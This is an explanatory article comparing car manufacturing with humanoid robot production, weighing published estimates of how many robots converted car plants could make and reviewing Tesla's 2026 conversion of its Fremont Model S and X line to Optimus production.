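# How many humanoid robots could the world's car factories make?

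## What a car plant does and what a humanoid robot contains

Humanoid robots have two arms and hands, move on legs or a wheeled base, and do work laid out for people: carrying crates, loading machines, fitting parts. Companies in China and the United States already sell them, so far in small numbers. The car industry makes tens of millions of much heavier machines every year. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) judge that car assembly is mechanically closer to humanoid assembly than most other factory work is. This scale and similarity are why people consider conversion, which means refitting existing car plants to make robots. Tesla plans to do this with part of its factory in Fremont, California, and *Tesla to End Model X, S Production* (Moore, 2026) reports a stated capacity of up to 1 million robots a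 year. Some forecasters of very fast AI-driven growth think the whole car industry could make around a billion robots a year, while studies that add up factories and components estimate a few million a year by 2030.

Those estimates differ by a factor of several hundred, partly because the forecasters make different assumptions about what a car plant does and what a robot contains.

### From steel coil to finished car

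What most people call a car factory is an assembly plant, and it does four jobs in a fixed order.

Car production starts with stamping. Sheet steel or aluminium arrives in coils, which a machine unrolls and cuts into flat blanks. A row of presses then squeezes each blank between matching steel moulds, called dies, until it has the shape of a door skin, a roof or a floor panel. The presses work with forces of up to thousands of tonnes and finish a panel every few seconds. Each set of dies makes only one panel design, so the plant runs a batch, then swaps the dies for the next.

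In the body shop, hundreds of robot arms clamp the panels and join them with glue, rivets and several thousand spot welds. The result is a bare metal shell called the body-in-white. The clamps and fixtures suit one family of body shapes, so a new model usually means rebuilding much of the shop.

The shell then goes to the paint shop, where conveyors carry it through cleaning baths and a tank in which an electric current deposits a rust-resistant coat. Sealant, primer, colour and clear lacquer follow, with time in long ovens between stages. The shell spends hours in the paint shop, which usually uses more energy than any other part of the plant.

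Then the shell joins the final assembly line, where workers fit the wiring, dashboard, glass and seats as it moves past them. At one station a lift raises the engine or battery and the axles into the shell. The car then gets its wheels, fluids and software and is tested on rollers. Most of the plant's workers are on this line, because robots still handle limp cables and awkward clips badly. People disagree about how much of the equipment in these four shops would help a robot maker, since a humanoid has no large sheet-metal shell.

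Most of what workers fit on the final line is made in other buildings. Engines and gearboxes come from separate plants with foundries and cutting machines. The International Energy Agency's 2025 report *What Next for the Global Car Industry?* divides suppliers into tiers. Component suppliers deliver whole subsystems such as exhausts or interiors, parts suppliers sell them gears and pistons, and material suppliers provide the steel, aluminium, plastics and rubber. Carmakers typically make the body and the engine or electric motor themselves, and either make gearboxes or buy them. The supplier trade was worth about USD 1.3 trillion in 2024, more than 40% of the market for cars.

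The IEA attributes about 55% of the cost of a small petrol SUV from an American plant to the carmaker's own operations (structure, engine, painting and assembly), about 35% to the main bought-in components and 10% to distribution. Even a well-equipped assembly plant therefore cannot make cars without its suppliers. In 2021 a shortage of chips, which account for a small fraction of a car's cost, cut world output by an estimated 9.5 million cars.

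### Output and capacity

Annual counts of the world's vehicles differ by what they include. *Auto industry growth shifted east in 2025 amid global repositioning*, from OICA, the carmakers' world federation, counts 96.4 million vehicles for 2025, including trucks and buses. S&P Global (2026) puts the 24.8 million vehicles of Chinese-origin brands at about 26.5% of the world total, which implies a total of 93 to 94 million. For cars alone, the steel-trade site Eurometal reports 78.7 million, citing ACEA, the European carmakers' association. Most discussions of robot conversion use "about 90 million", a loose figure for all vehicles that overstates the number of cars by more than a tenth.

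A line's stated capacity is the yearly output it is designed or announced to reach, which depends on how many hours the owner assumes it will run. A line that finishes 60 cars an hour, over two eight-hour shifts and 250 days, makes 240,000 cars a year. An eight-hour night shift would raise that to 360,000 with the same machines.

According to the IEA, the world's car plants had a stated capacity of more than 150 million cars a year at the end of 2024, while sales were around 80 million. Just over half of the capacity was in use. American plants ran at close to 80% of capacity, Mexican plants at up to 95%, and European plants at below 60%. In China, official statistics give a rate of just under 72% for early 2025, but international datasets suggest about 50%. The IEA's other figures support the lower estimate. China has 40% of world capacity, or about 60 million cars a year, and made 27 million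 cars in 2024, or 45% of its capacity.

A conversion estimate can therefore start from the about 80 million cars actually made each year or from the 150 million that the plants could make on paper. The unused capacity, some 70 million cars a year, is not all free space for robots, because a plant that runs at 60% rarely has two-fifths of its floor empty. It usually has a full-length line that runs slowly or for fewer shifts. To free a building, a carmaker has to move models together into fewer plants and close the rest. *Europe's Automotive Overcapacity Imperative* (2026), a white paper from the consultancy BCG, estimates that if European plants ran at its benchmark of 80%, the surplus would be about 5.4 million vehicles a year, or the output of more than 35 assembly plants.

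### Inside a humanoid robot

A humanoid's frame is usually made of aluminium, other light alloys and plastic, and its torso houses the battery and computer. The robot has cameras in its head, an inertial sensor that measures tilt and acceleration so that it can balance, and touch or force sensors in its hands and feet that register contact. The computer uses these readings to update the target positions of the joints many times a second. Some of these parts are familiar to carmakers. Tesla, for example, said in 2022 that its Optimus prototype used the driving-computer chip from its cars.

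Most of the mechanical difficulty in a humanoid robot is in the joints, which are moved by actuators. An actuator combines a motor with gearing or a screw, bearings, sensors and drive electronics, usually in one housing.

Electric motors spin fast but produce little turning force, or torque, while a robot's joints need to turn slowly with a lot of torque. Holding a 5 kg box 60 cm from the shoulder takes about 29 newton-metres of torque at the shoulder (the box's weight of 49 newtons × 0.6 metres), not counting the weight of the arm. A motor that fits inside a shoulder can sustain perhaps one newton-metre, at thousands of turns a minute.

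A reducer closes that gap. It is precision gearing that trades speed for torque. With a ratio of 50 to 1, the motor has to supply only 29 ÷ 50, or about 0.6 newton-metres, plus something for friction, and 3,000 turns a minute at the motor become 60 at the shoulder. Denain and Rivière describe three main types and where robot makers put them:

- Planetary reducers have a central gear that drives several small gears around the inside of a toothed ring. They go into load-bearing joints such as those of the thigh.
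- Cycloidal reducers use a lobed disc that wobbles inside a ring of pins, and they tolerate shocks well. They are common in elbows.
- Strain wave reducers are the most compact, and suit wrists and fingers. An oval plug turns inside a thin, flexible toothed cup and presses it against a rigid ring with slightly more teeth. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring 202, each full turn of the plug shifts the cup by two teeth, a reduction of 100 to 1 in a single stage.

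Some limbs instead need a strong straight push, much as a muscle works across a knee, and there a screw replaces the reducer. The motor turns a nut or a threaded shaft, and the thread converts the rotation into travel along the shaft. The force equals 2π times the torque, divided by the distance the screw travels per turn, less friction. A motor that gives 2 newton-metres, on a screw that travels 5 mm per turn and loses a fifth to friction, pushes with about 2,000 newtons, enough to hold up 200 kg. A planetary roller screw has threaded rollers between the shaft and the nut, which spread the load over many lines of contact, so a slim screw can bear a heavy load. Factories must grind the threads to within a few thousandths of a millimetre. Tesla used such screws in the 2022 Optimus and showed one of its linear actuators lifting a half-tonne concert piano.

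An encoder measures the angle of a shaft. The drive electronics use that reading to time the current in the motor, and the robot's control software uses it to calculate where the limbs are. An encoder that divides a full turn into 16,384 steps resolves about 0.02 of a degree, or about a quarter of a millimetre at the end of a 60 cm arm. Many actuators have one encoder on the motor and another on the output side, because gears flex and have a little play.

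All of this machinery is familiar to the car industry. The IEA describes the drive of a battery-electric car as a motor, its power electronics and a reducer. A car needs only one to three such sets, and the reducer can be simple, while a humanoid needs dozens of small sets, several of them with much more precise gearing. Denain and Rivière count 20 to 40 reducers in a typical robot. The modest robot in their parts list has 6 planetary reducers, 4 cycloidal ones and, going by their totals, about 12 strain wave ones. Whether the world makes enough of these components is a separate question, and the lower estimates depend on the answer.

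Hands can more than double a humanoid's joint count. Each hand of the 2022 Optimus had 6 actuators for 11 joints, so the two hands added 12 actuators to the 28 in the rest of the body. NEO, a newer household robot from 1X, has 75 joints by the company's count, 44 of them in the hands. Its motors move the joints by pulling on tendons, so it probably needs less precision gearing than the joint count suggests.

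Denain and Rivière give the current Optimus roughly 50 actuators per hand, but that is more likely the total for both hands. Tesla has described a hand with 22 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), so 50 actuators per hand would mean more than two for each. They also expect that hands this complex could triple the number of reducers in a robot. Adding 50 to the 22 reducers in their parts list gives 72, a little over three times as many, whereas adding 100 would give more than five times as many.

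### The two side by side

Four robots whose makers have published specifications show the range. Unitree, a Chinese company better known for four-legged robots, sells the small G1. NEO is even lighter for its height. Figure, a Californian start-up, builds the Figure 03 at close to adult size. The Optimus figures are for the 2022 prototype, which Tesla described in unusual detail; later versions differ.

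| | Car | Humanoid robot |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 1,490 kg (average European combustion car, 2022); battery cars typically 20–30% more | NEO 30 kg; G1 35 kg; Figure 03 61 kg; Optimus 73 kg |
| Parts | About 30,000, counting every screw | About 10,000 unique parts (Musk, for Optimus) |
| Motors | 1 to 3 drive motors in a battery car, plus dozens of small ones for windows, seats, pumps and fans | G1 23 to 43; Optimus 40; NEO 75 joints |
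| Battery | 65 kWh (average battery car, 2024) | G1 about 0.4 kWh; NEO 0.8 kWh; Figure 03 and Optimus 2.3 kWh |
| Price | About USD 35,000 (world average, 2024) | G1 from USD 16,000 at launch; NEO USD 20,000 |
| Output in 2025 | 78.7 million | About 16,000 |

An average car weighs as much as 20 to 50 of these robots, and the billion-a-year estimate is based on that ratio. The battery ratio is similar or larger, since one car pack holds as much energy as 28 Optimus packs. Tesla gave a draw of about 500 watts for brisk walking, which empties the 2.3 kWh Optimus pack in under five hours, so a robot that works a full shift has to recharge or swap its battery.

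The lower price is for a G1 without dexterous hands, which can walk but do little manual work. Early prices may also be above or below what the robots cost to make.

The part counts for a car and for Optimus measure different things. The usual figure of 30,000 for a car, which Toyota among others gives, counts every piece down to the smallest screw, so 200 identical bolts add 200 to the total. Elon Musk's figure of 10,000 for Optimus counts unique parts, so the same bolts would add one. A robot that used each of its 10,000 unique parts three times on average would contain 30,000 pieces, as many as the car. The figures are therefore not evidence that a humanoid is three times simpler. Both counts also depend on choices such as whether to treat a bought-in motor as one part or several dozen. The number of unique parts is probably more useful to a factory planner, because each one needs a drawing,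 a supplier and a quality check before the first robot leaves the line.

The gap is widest in the last row of the table. Epoch AI estimates output of 16,000 humanoids in 2025, or one for about every 4,900 cars. Output doubled roughly every six months between 2022 and 2025, but Denain and Rivière, who made the estimate, distrust that trend because it began from a few hundred machines and most buyers so far have wanted a humanoid for research or marketing. Few of today's humanoids do much useful work. Sales of conventional robot arms, a mature product with steady industrial demand, are about 570,000 a year and take about eight years to double.

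### Why the number matters

The question comes up mainly in discussions of an industrial explosion, a hypothesised period in which automated factories and robots build more of themselves at a rising rate. In such scenarios, AI software becomes good enough to do most manual work and can spread to every suitable machine within days, but the machines have to be built in factories. Billions of people do physical work, so how soon robots could take over that work depends on how many are made each year. Supplying one robot for each of a billion manual workers would take a year at a billion robots a year, but more than three centuries at a constant 3 million a year. Output would not stay constant, because robots could help to build more robots. But Denain and Rivière expect that help to matter only after a large number of capable machines are at work, and ordinary factories with human staff would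 have to make those first. Car plants are the largest stock of such factories that might be refitted to make robots.

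## The mass estimate of a billion robots a year

The forecasters who arrive at about a billion robots a year divide the yearly tonnage of cars by the weight of a robot. This mass estimate assumes that the car industry could turn about as many tonnes of metal, plastic and electronics into robots each year as it now turns into cars. Most of these forecasters build on Carl Shulman, a researcher who has advised the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in 2023 in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*.

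### Shulman's comparison of two industries

In Shulman's scenario, AI systems have already overtaken people at research and engineering, and there are enough computers to run the equivalent of hundreds of millions of researchers. The economy is then short of machines to do physical work. AI could operate the existing robots very well, but there are few of them. Shulman put the output of industrial robots at hundreds of thousands a year, the price of some of the nicer ones at about USD 50,000, and the industry's revenue at tens of billions of dollars. He said hands are probably the scarcest part, and that companies make them in very small numbers partly because nobody has the software to control them.

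He compared this with a car industry that makes over 60 million cars a year and takes in over USD 2 trillion, about 40 to 100 times the robot makers' revenue. He said converting that capacity would be "one of the things to do". His precedent was the Second World War, when American industry switched from civilian to military production over several years without superhuman managers directing each step. If the converted car industry made a similar mass of robots, he said, "that's enough for a billion human size robots a year".

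He did not show the calculation, but it can be reconstructed. Sixty million cars at 1,500 kg each weigh 90 billion kg, enough for a billion robots of 90 kg each. This assumes that every kilogram of car becomes a kilogram of robot, with no loss.

Shulman himself raised the objection that a kilogram of car is worth "somewhat less" than a kilogram of high-end robot. The gap is wide at today's prices. An average car costs about USD 23 per kilogram, a Unitree G1 about USD 460 and a NEO about USD 670. He answered that AI would remove most of the wage bill, because wages mostly pay for skill and education and only a little for moving hands and lifting objects. But removing wages would close a twentyfold gap only if they made up 95% of a robot's price, so his argument also depends on large cuts in other costs. Later in the interview he guessed that larger scale, better designs and the replacement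 of human thinking could cut costs tenfold or more, to perhaps USD 5,000 a robot. A billion robots would then cost USD 5 trillion, two and a half times the car industry's revenue.

People would do much of the early work. Shulman pictured a worker with a phone and a headset, guided through each movement by an AI that knows the whole process. Even in a modern factory, he argued, workers spend only a limited part of their time on physical motion and the rest on looking and deciding. If physical motion is about 10% of all work today, a rich country could expand its manual labour roughly tenfold by moving people out of offices. With that labour the robot industry could outgrow the car industry. Ten times the car industry would make 10 billion humanoids a year and would still be only about a third of today's economy, by his reckoning. (He put the car industry at 2 to 3% of the economy, so 20 to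 30% would be closer.)

After that, robots would build the factories. Shulman expected the first phase, in which people and converted car plants make robots until the robots can do more physical work than all human workers, to take less than a year. He expected the number of robots to double every few months from then on. An owner today spreads the cost of a factory over perhaps ten years, but an industry that doubles every year has to earn most of it back in the first year, which raises the capital cost of each robot about tenfold. He thought savings from scale and AI, also about tenfold, would offset that increase. Both figures are rough guesses, and his estimate of the speed of growth depends on them cancelling out.

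### Todd's arithmetic

Shulman made the estimate in passing. Benjamin Todd wrote it out so that others could check it in a January 2025 blog post, *How quickly could robots scale up?* Todd co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which reposted the piece with a note that he had written it in a personal capacity. He says that robots today "barely have the dexterity of a toddler" and asks how fast output could grow if their software and hardware became good enough for many physical jobs.

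He first argues that buyers would want that many. He starts from a current price of USD 100,000 and assumes a learning rate of 20%, meaning costs fall by a fifth each time production doubles. Solar power has the same learning rate, and estimates for other industries run from 5 to 40%. A thousandfold increase in output is about ten doublings, and 0.8^10 is about 0.11, so the price falls to roughly USD 10,000. Because a humanoid uses far less material than a car, he thinks a further tenfold fall to USD 1,000 is plausible. He then doubles that to USD 2,000 in case precise joints stay hard to make.

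A USD 10,000 robot that works around the clock for three years costs about USD 0.40 an hour. Maintenance roughly doubles that, and electricity adds about USD 0.03. The computing to run the AI might cost USD 10 an hour at first, but Todd expects it to become negligible within six years because software efficiency improves about threefold a year. He estimates a running cost of under USD 1 an hour, and perhaps under USD 0.20, which is 10 to 100 times less than a worker costs in a rich country. Since billions of people do physical jobs, he thinks demand could quickly reach a billion robots a year, and eventually perhaps 10 billion. If each robot lasts three years, making a billion a year would maintain a fleet of 3 billion.

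The supply side takes him only a few lines, and it is the part that others quote:

- World production is about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kg each, they weigh 135 billion kg.
- A robot weighs about 80 kg, so the same tonnage would make 1.7 billion robots.
- At 50% conversion efficiency, the figure is about 0.84 billion, which Todd rounds to a billion, "perhaps in under 5 years".

The calculation estimates how many robots could be made per year, but not how long the scale-up would take. The five-year figure rests on Todd's remark that car companies switched to planes and tanks "in a matter of years" during the Second World War, and on the huge profits that cheap robot labour would offer. He asks readers who know about manufacturing how feasible the conclusion is, warns that some other input, such as a particular type of sensor, might run short, and adds in his summary that the scale-up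 "could also take much longer".

The price and quantity estimates are more consistent than the short post makes clear. Extending Todd's 20% learning rate from 10 million robots a year to a billion gives a price of about USD 2,500, close to the USD 2,000 he reached by comparing materials. A billion robots at USD 2,000 would sell for USD 2 trillion, about the car industry's revenue in Shulman's comparison. The estimates by mass and by value therefore match at a billion robots a year, but only once the price has fallen fiftyfold.

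Todd also estimates how long it would take to reach a billion robots a year without using car plants. Going from 10,000 a year to a billion takes about 17 doublings, or about 17 years if output doubles every year, as Tesla's car output did in many years. Fortune (2026) has since reported a Bank of America projection of 90,000 humanoids shipped in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. Growing from 1.2 million to a billion takes almost ten more doublings, which at one a year would take until about 2040.

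He expects AI to shorten any such path. Advanced AI could manage factory construction, and the first robots could work on the sites day and night. He guesses that with help from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best people at almost everything, a scale-up could run 2 to 10 times faster than history suggests. That would cut the 17 years to between about 1.7 and 8.5 years. At the fast end, converting car plants would hardly matter, because new factories would reach the same output nearly as soon. Conversion makes the most difference if AI speeds up construction only a little.

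### How far the answer moves

The whole estimate is one formula:

robots a year = vehicles a year × mass of a vehicle × share of plants converted × efficiency ÷ mass of a robot

Todd does not define the efficiency term. It probably means that a plant which makes two tonnes of cars today would make one tonne of robots after conversion. The table shows how many millions of robots a year this would give for 135 billion kg of vehicles if every plant were converted.

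| Robot weight | 100% efficiency | 50% | 25% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 kg (G1) | 3,860 | 1,930 | 960 | 390 |
| 60 kg (about a Figure 03) | 2,250 | 1,130 | 560 | 230 |
| 80 kg (Todd's assumption) | 1,690 | 840 | 420 | 170 |
| 100 kg | 1,350 | 680 | 340 | 140 |

Every figure is proportional to the share of plants converted. With Todd's other assumptions, half the plants would make 420 million robots a year and a tenth would make 84 million. Europe's surplus of about 5.4 million vehicles a year would correspond to some 50 million robots.

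Todd's estimate depends less on the car figure than on the efficiency. He gets 840 million robots a year from 90 million vehicles at 1,500 kg each. Using the 78.7 million cars made in 2025, at 1,490 kg each, would lower that to about 730 million. Using the plants' full stated capacity of 150 million cars, at 1,500 kg each, would raise it to 1.4 billion.

People who hold this view are relaxed about errors in the estimate because even a much lower figure would support their claim that car plants could transform robot supply. If Todd's estimate is ten times too high, the car industry could make only 84 million robots a year. That would still be more than 5,000 times the 16,000 humanoids that companies made in 2025, and 70 times Bank of America's projection for 2030.

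That defence holds only if the error stays within a factor of ten, and the robot-weight rows of the table give a reason to doubt that it does. The formula implies that factories could make more than twice as many 35 kg robots as 80 kg ones. The lighter robot needs less metal, which was probably never the hard part of production, but it has about as many joints, and each still needs an actuator.

### What Todd's readers objected to

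A reader commenting under Todd's post disputed the idea that the factory itself sets the limit. Plants usually stop because parts fail to arrive, the reader wrote, and a large car plant depends on several layers of suppliers across a whole region. The reader also argued that cars, especially electric ones, are simple and tolerate small errors. Robots would need fine mechanical assembly in volume and a full-body calibration of each unit, and workers still build comparable machines by hand in laboratories. The reader estimated 20 years, but assumed a robot with 240 degrees of freedom. That is several times more than the humanoids now on sale have, so the comment probably overstates the difficulty, though the point about suppliers does not depend on that number.

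Todd also shared the post on a discussion forum, where readers focused on the formula. One pointed out that the industry would never convert completely, because people would still buy cars, and cars would become more valuable as fewer plants made them. Todd replied that half the plants could still make half a billion robots a year, which doesn't change the basic picture.

The same reader accepted the comparison by weight but wanted a large correction for the number of motors and joints. Under Todd's assumptions, a 1,500 kg car weighs as much as 19 robots of 80 kg, and a plant at 50% efficiency would make 9 robots in place of each car. Nine robots with 40 actuators each, as in the 2022 Optimus, contain 360 actuators, while a battery car has a few drive motors and dozens of small, simple ones. Todd agreed that somebody ought to work out the conversion efficiency properly, but he also noted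 that robots have lighter parts, which he had heard makes them easier to produce.

Another reader suggested assuming that a kilogram of robot takes twice as much processing as a kilogram of car on average, and ten times as much for a small fraction of the weight. Todd called the factor of two reasonable and said he should have included it. Combining it with the 50% he already had would bring his figure down to about 420 million. He did not think this changed much, because he had only aimed for the right order of magnitude (the nearest power of ten), and many robots would weigh less or would not be humanoid. He himself raised lithium for batteries as a possible limit.

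Someone with experience of Mexican factories raised maintenance costs as a concern. Technicians from the equipment makers constantly fly in to service the machines there, and a car that ran 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years and wear out several engines and transmissions. Todd conceded that his estimate of hardware costs could be too low by a factor of two. By his figures, a robot would still be far cheaper than a worker in a rich country.

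### Kokotajlo's five years and one year

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, gave a timetable in the same discussion, calling his numbers wild guesses. He first considered a world run by humans who treat humanoid robots as the key to winning a war. From a quick look at data on combat aircraft in the Second World War, he thought production had grown about tenfold in one to two years early on, then slowed to roughly doubling each year. He concluded that robot output might grow tenfold a year, from 10,000 a year to a billion a year five years later.

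Todd's evidence supports a slower path. Two years of tenfold growth would take output from 10,000 to 1 million. If it then doubled each year, as he says aircraft production did, reaching a billion would take another ten years, for a total of 12. Todd acknowledged that tenfold growth for five years running "sounds like a lot" and that wartime industry had not quite achieved it. He thought profit margins of 90 to 99% on early robots would create an enormous incentive, but granted that incentives and coordination were probably stronger in the war.

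In Kokotajlo's second case, superintelligent AIs direct everything and the government waives the usual rules. Using the records of companies such as Tesla, Ford and Boston Dynamics, along with the designs of existing robots, the AIs might need only a week to plan how to refit existing factories. Carrying out the plan might take six months and bring output to a million slightly improved robots a year. That is a hundredfold increase in half a year, compared with tenfold in a full year under human management. Kokotajlo argued that SpaceX seems to move about five times faster than Blue Origin, and he expected a superintelligence to outdo Elon Musk by at least as much as Musk outdoes typical competitors. He guessed that robot output would reach a billion a year about a year after superintelligence arrives. Todd agreed that a further fivefold speed-up sounded plausible, which would shorten five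 years to one.

The comparison between companies is weaker than it looks, because SpaceX is faster than Blue Origin partly through choices about design and risk, and both companies buy from existing suppliers. A robot maker that wants to grow a hundredfold in six months needs the makers of gears, bearings and machine tools to grow with it, and nobody has observed a company speed up a whole supply chain that much.

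One participant also asked whether it might take a decade just to reach 10,000 good robots a year, if today's are too clumsy for the work that matters. Another person replied that software holds robots back more than hardware does. They said a hand as capable as a human one is difficult but possible to build, and that cars and humanoids share batteries, chips, motors and sensors, with similar tolerances. They added that a robot maker does not need a gigapress, the very large casting machine that Tesla uses for car bodies. That makes robots easier to produce in a new factory, but it also means that some of a converted car plant's most expensive equipment would have no use.

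### What Forethought and AI 2027 take from it

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites Todd twice but does not adopt his estimate of a billion robots a year. It first cites him to support the claim that, once someone has developed perfect humanoid robots, factories will take years to produce millions of them. An appendix on how fast robots could multiply then cites his post as a sketch of how existing factories and machines could switch to making robots. Davidson and Hadshar expect this switch to speed up early growth, before robot makers have to build new plants. They call their paper a rough research note and say they have limited confidence in its methods, including the approach behind their estimate that robot numbers might at first double in about a year.

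They estimate that AI guidance might make individual workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that office staff who switch to manual work might double the workforce. Together, these changes might raise physical output about tenfold. This is close to what Shulman assumed in 2023, though they support parts of it with studies of how much workers and firms differ.

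*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, gives much lower figures. It follows a fictional American AI company, OpenBrain, and has two endings. The company buys car plants in the ending where it slows down to make its AI safe. According to that ending's entry for February 2028, the United States builds about a million cars a month, and someone who bought and converted 10% of the factories "might be able to make 100,000 robots per month". OpenBrain, by then worth USD 10 trillion, begins buying and converting factories.

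That is one robot for each car, about a ninth of what Todd's arithmetic implies. At the same ratio, all the world's car plants would make about 90 million robots a year. The story then projects a million robots a month by mid-2028, but that total also includes self-driving vehicles and specialised assembly equipment. It does not show how output gets from 100,000 to a million. A footnote acknowledges that nobody has converted assembly lines so fast before, but defends the speed by arguing that superintelligences could instruct every worker over a phone and track every supplier's deliveries.

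In the other ending, where the race between companies and countries continues, the United States and China create special zones for new factories in 2028 and produce a million new robots a month by the end of that year. That is 12 million a year, or about one-eightieth of a billion. Superintelligent AI arrives in late 2027 in this ending, so the forum comment Kokotajlo wrote a few months before the scenario came out would have put output near a billion a year by the end of 2028. The scenario's plan does include converting existing factories, as countries did in the Second World War. An appendix assumes this happens about five times faster than it did historically, a figure its authors are "very uncertain" about.

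Kokotajlo and Lifland also use weight to argue that a robot economy could reproduce itself in less than a year. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tonnes each, or 1.5 million tonnes. They estimate the plant's weight by comparing it with the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tonnes and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. The Shanghai plant has 4.5 million square feet, so at the same weight per square foot it would weigh about 600,000 tonnes. It probably weighs less, because it does not need a skyscraper's supports, so it makes more than twice its own weight in cars each year. But this counts only the assembly plant. The steel works, battery factories and parts suppliers that feed it would also have to be reproduced, and including them would give a longer doubling time.

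## What Tesla and other carmakers say and have done

Shulman, Todd and Kokotajlo made their estimates without data from a refitted car line. Tesla has since replaced a car line in Fremont with a line for humanoid robots, and it reported the first robots from that line in October 2026. This is the main current test of converting car factories to make robots. So far it has shown how fast one company can clear and re-equip a building, but not how many robots the building can make.

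### The line Tesla gave up

General Motors built the Fremont plant in the early 1960s, and Tesla bought it in 2010. Until this year Tesla made four models there. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), a report to shareholders, lists a capacity at Fremont of more than 550,000 a year for the Model 3 and Model Y, its cheaper and far more popular cars. Tesla used to put the capacity of the line for the older, more expensive Model S saloon and Model X SUV at about 100,000 a year.

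The line made far fewer cars than that. Press reports put its recent output at about 30,000 a year. Tesla does not publish the number, but it must have been below 53,900 in 2025, because Tesla made that many vehicles other than the Model 3 and Y, including the Cybertruck pickup as well as the S and X. At 30,000 cars, the line ran at 30% of its capacity and made less than 2% of Tesla's 1.65 million vehicles that year.

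Tesla therefore lost little by ending Model S and X production. It will keep making the Model 3 and Y at Fremont and use only the S and X space for robots, according to CBS News' *Tesla will end Model S and X production*. Tesla has not offered to convert a line whose cars sell well. It has a large backlog of car orders and says a shortage of battery packs limits its car output. A carmaker that converted a busy line would give up much more revenue for the same floor space.

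### From the last car to the first robot

Musk announced the change on an earnings call on 28 January 2026. Tesla would stop making the Model S and X in the second quarter and start its first robot line before the end of the year, according to a press report carried by TechYes (2026). The million robots a year was an eventual capacity with no target date. In April, Tesla told shareholders that it had designed the line for 1 million robots a year and that preparations would begin within weeks.

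Tesla built the last Model S and X in May. It then removed the old equipment in 46 days, according to a Russian news article, *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026). In July, Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) confirmed that the old lines were gone and that installation of the robot lines had begun. Output of "other models" fell from 13,775 in the first quarter to 8,822 in the second. That fits the end of S and X production partway through the quarter, although changes in Cybertruck output may explain some of the drop.

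Tesla began producing Optimus robots between its July update and 21 October, when it announced the start of production in its third-quarter report. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) reproduces the post in which Tesla calls the machines "the first production-quality bots we've built". Less than six months passed between the last car and the first of these robots.

That is fast, but Tesla did a lot of the work before May. It had been developing Optimus since 2021, and it could order or make equipment for the new line while the old one was still running. The gap is the time the floor was out of use. A carmaker without a robot design would also need years of development.

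Tesla scrapped the S and X lines but kept the building, the site and the neighbouring car lines. Musk told shareholders in December that Tesla makes almost all the production equipment for Optimus itself, according to *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In its updates for the first half of the year, Tesla did not mention reusing any of the old machines, or how many of the line's workers moved to robots. The conversion may not have included the plant's presses and paint shops, since the Model 3 and Y still need that kind of equipment.

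If nearly all the machinery is new, the old car line's capacity is a poor guide to the robot line's. Tesla's goal of a million robots a year is ten for each car of the old line's stated annual capacity. If every car plant in the world could do the same, the total would be about 900 million robots a year. Tesla's ratio is close to the nine robots per car that Todd derived from weight, but Tesla has not explained how it arrived at a million.

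### How many robots the line makes

When Tesla announced that it had started producing Optimus robots, it did not say how many it had built or when sales would begin, according to Infobae's *Tesla comienza a fabricar robots Optimus* (2026). It marked the Fremont line as "Early Ramp" in its table of factories and set no production target, as EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) pointed out. Tesla warns under the table that installed capacity is not the same as the current production rate.

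A second Russian article, *Маск пообещал робота, который будет убирать посуду и выносить мусор* (2026), cites unnamed sources for the only output figure, which is hundreds of robots a week at Fremont in the third quarter, about ten times as many as in the second. Tesla was still dismantling the car lines for part of the second quarter, so any robots it made then must have come from a smaller pilot line. Some of the third-quarter robots may have come from that line too. The figure could be right, but nobody has confirmed it.

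If the true number was 500 a week, the line would make 26,000 robots a year, or 2.6% of its stated capacity. That is more than the 16,000 humanoids Epoch AI estimates the world made in 2025, so Tesla could become the largest maker of humanoid robots while using very little of the line's capacity.

Tesla's next target is 1,000 robots a week, as Schurman (2026) reported in *Tesla Targets 1,000 Optimus Robots Produced Weekly In Rapid Production Ramp-Up*. Full capacity is about 20,000 a week. On the October earnings call, Musk said that Tesla had installed the "vast majority" of the line and would need "a year, maybe longer" to reach full capacity, according to Owens (2026) in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*.

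Tesla is keeping its first robots for what it calls the Optimus Academy, where they practise tasks repeatedly and the recordings serve as training data. Musk thinks this will take 10,000 to 20,000 robots, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts Tesla's Optimus Robot Will Wash, Dry and Put Away*. At 500 a week, Tesla would need 20 to 40 weeks to build that many.

Optimus's software is still unfinished. At a robotics conference in Austin in November, a person remotely controlled one of the robots as it handed out snacks. Tesla has little reason to build 20,000 robots a week until they can do something useful without an operator.

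### Why Musk expects a slow start

Musk often promises early dates, but he has fairly consistently warned that output will rise slowly at first. In April he said that production is "always very slow in the beginning" and that Tesla would reach "significant numbers next year", according to a transcript on the investor site Equibles.

He gave his reasons in July, on Tesla's (2026) second-quarter earnings call. He said Optimus would be the hardest product to scale that Tesla had ever made, "because everything on the robot is new". When Tesla started making electric cars, it could buy wheels, mirrors, windscreens and body panels from companies that already made them for others. Nobody made the equivalent parts for Optimus, so Tesla had to build up suppliers from nothing or make the parts itself.

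He described the expected ramp as an S-curve, in which output stays low while engineers find and fix faults, climbs steeply once most stations on the line work, and levels off near capacity. He expected the period of low output to be long.

A new product with many new parts ramps up slowly because the most troublesome part limits the speed of the whole line. Dolphin Research's *Tesla (3Q25 Minutes)* (2025) records Musk making this point in October 2025 about Optimus's 10,000 unique parts. Suppose each part is present and correct 99.99% of the time, and faults occur independently. The chance that all 10,000 are right for a given robot is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, so nearly two robots in three would have to wait for a part or go back for repair. At 99.999% the chance rises to about 90%. Engineers spend most of the ramp making individual parts more reliable in this way. A car has many parts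 too, but most of them come from suppliers who have made something similar for decades.

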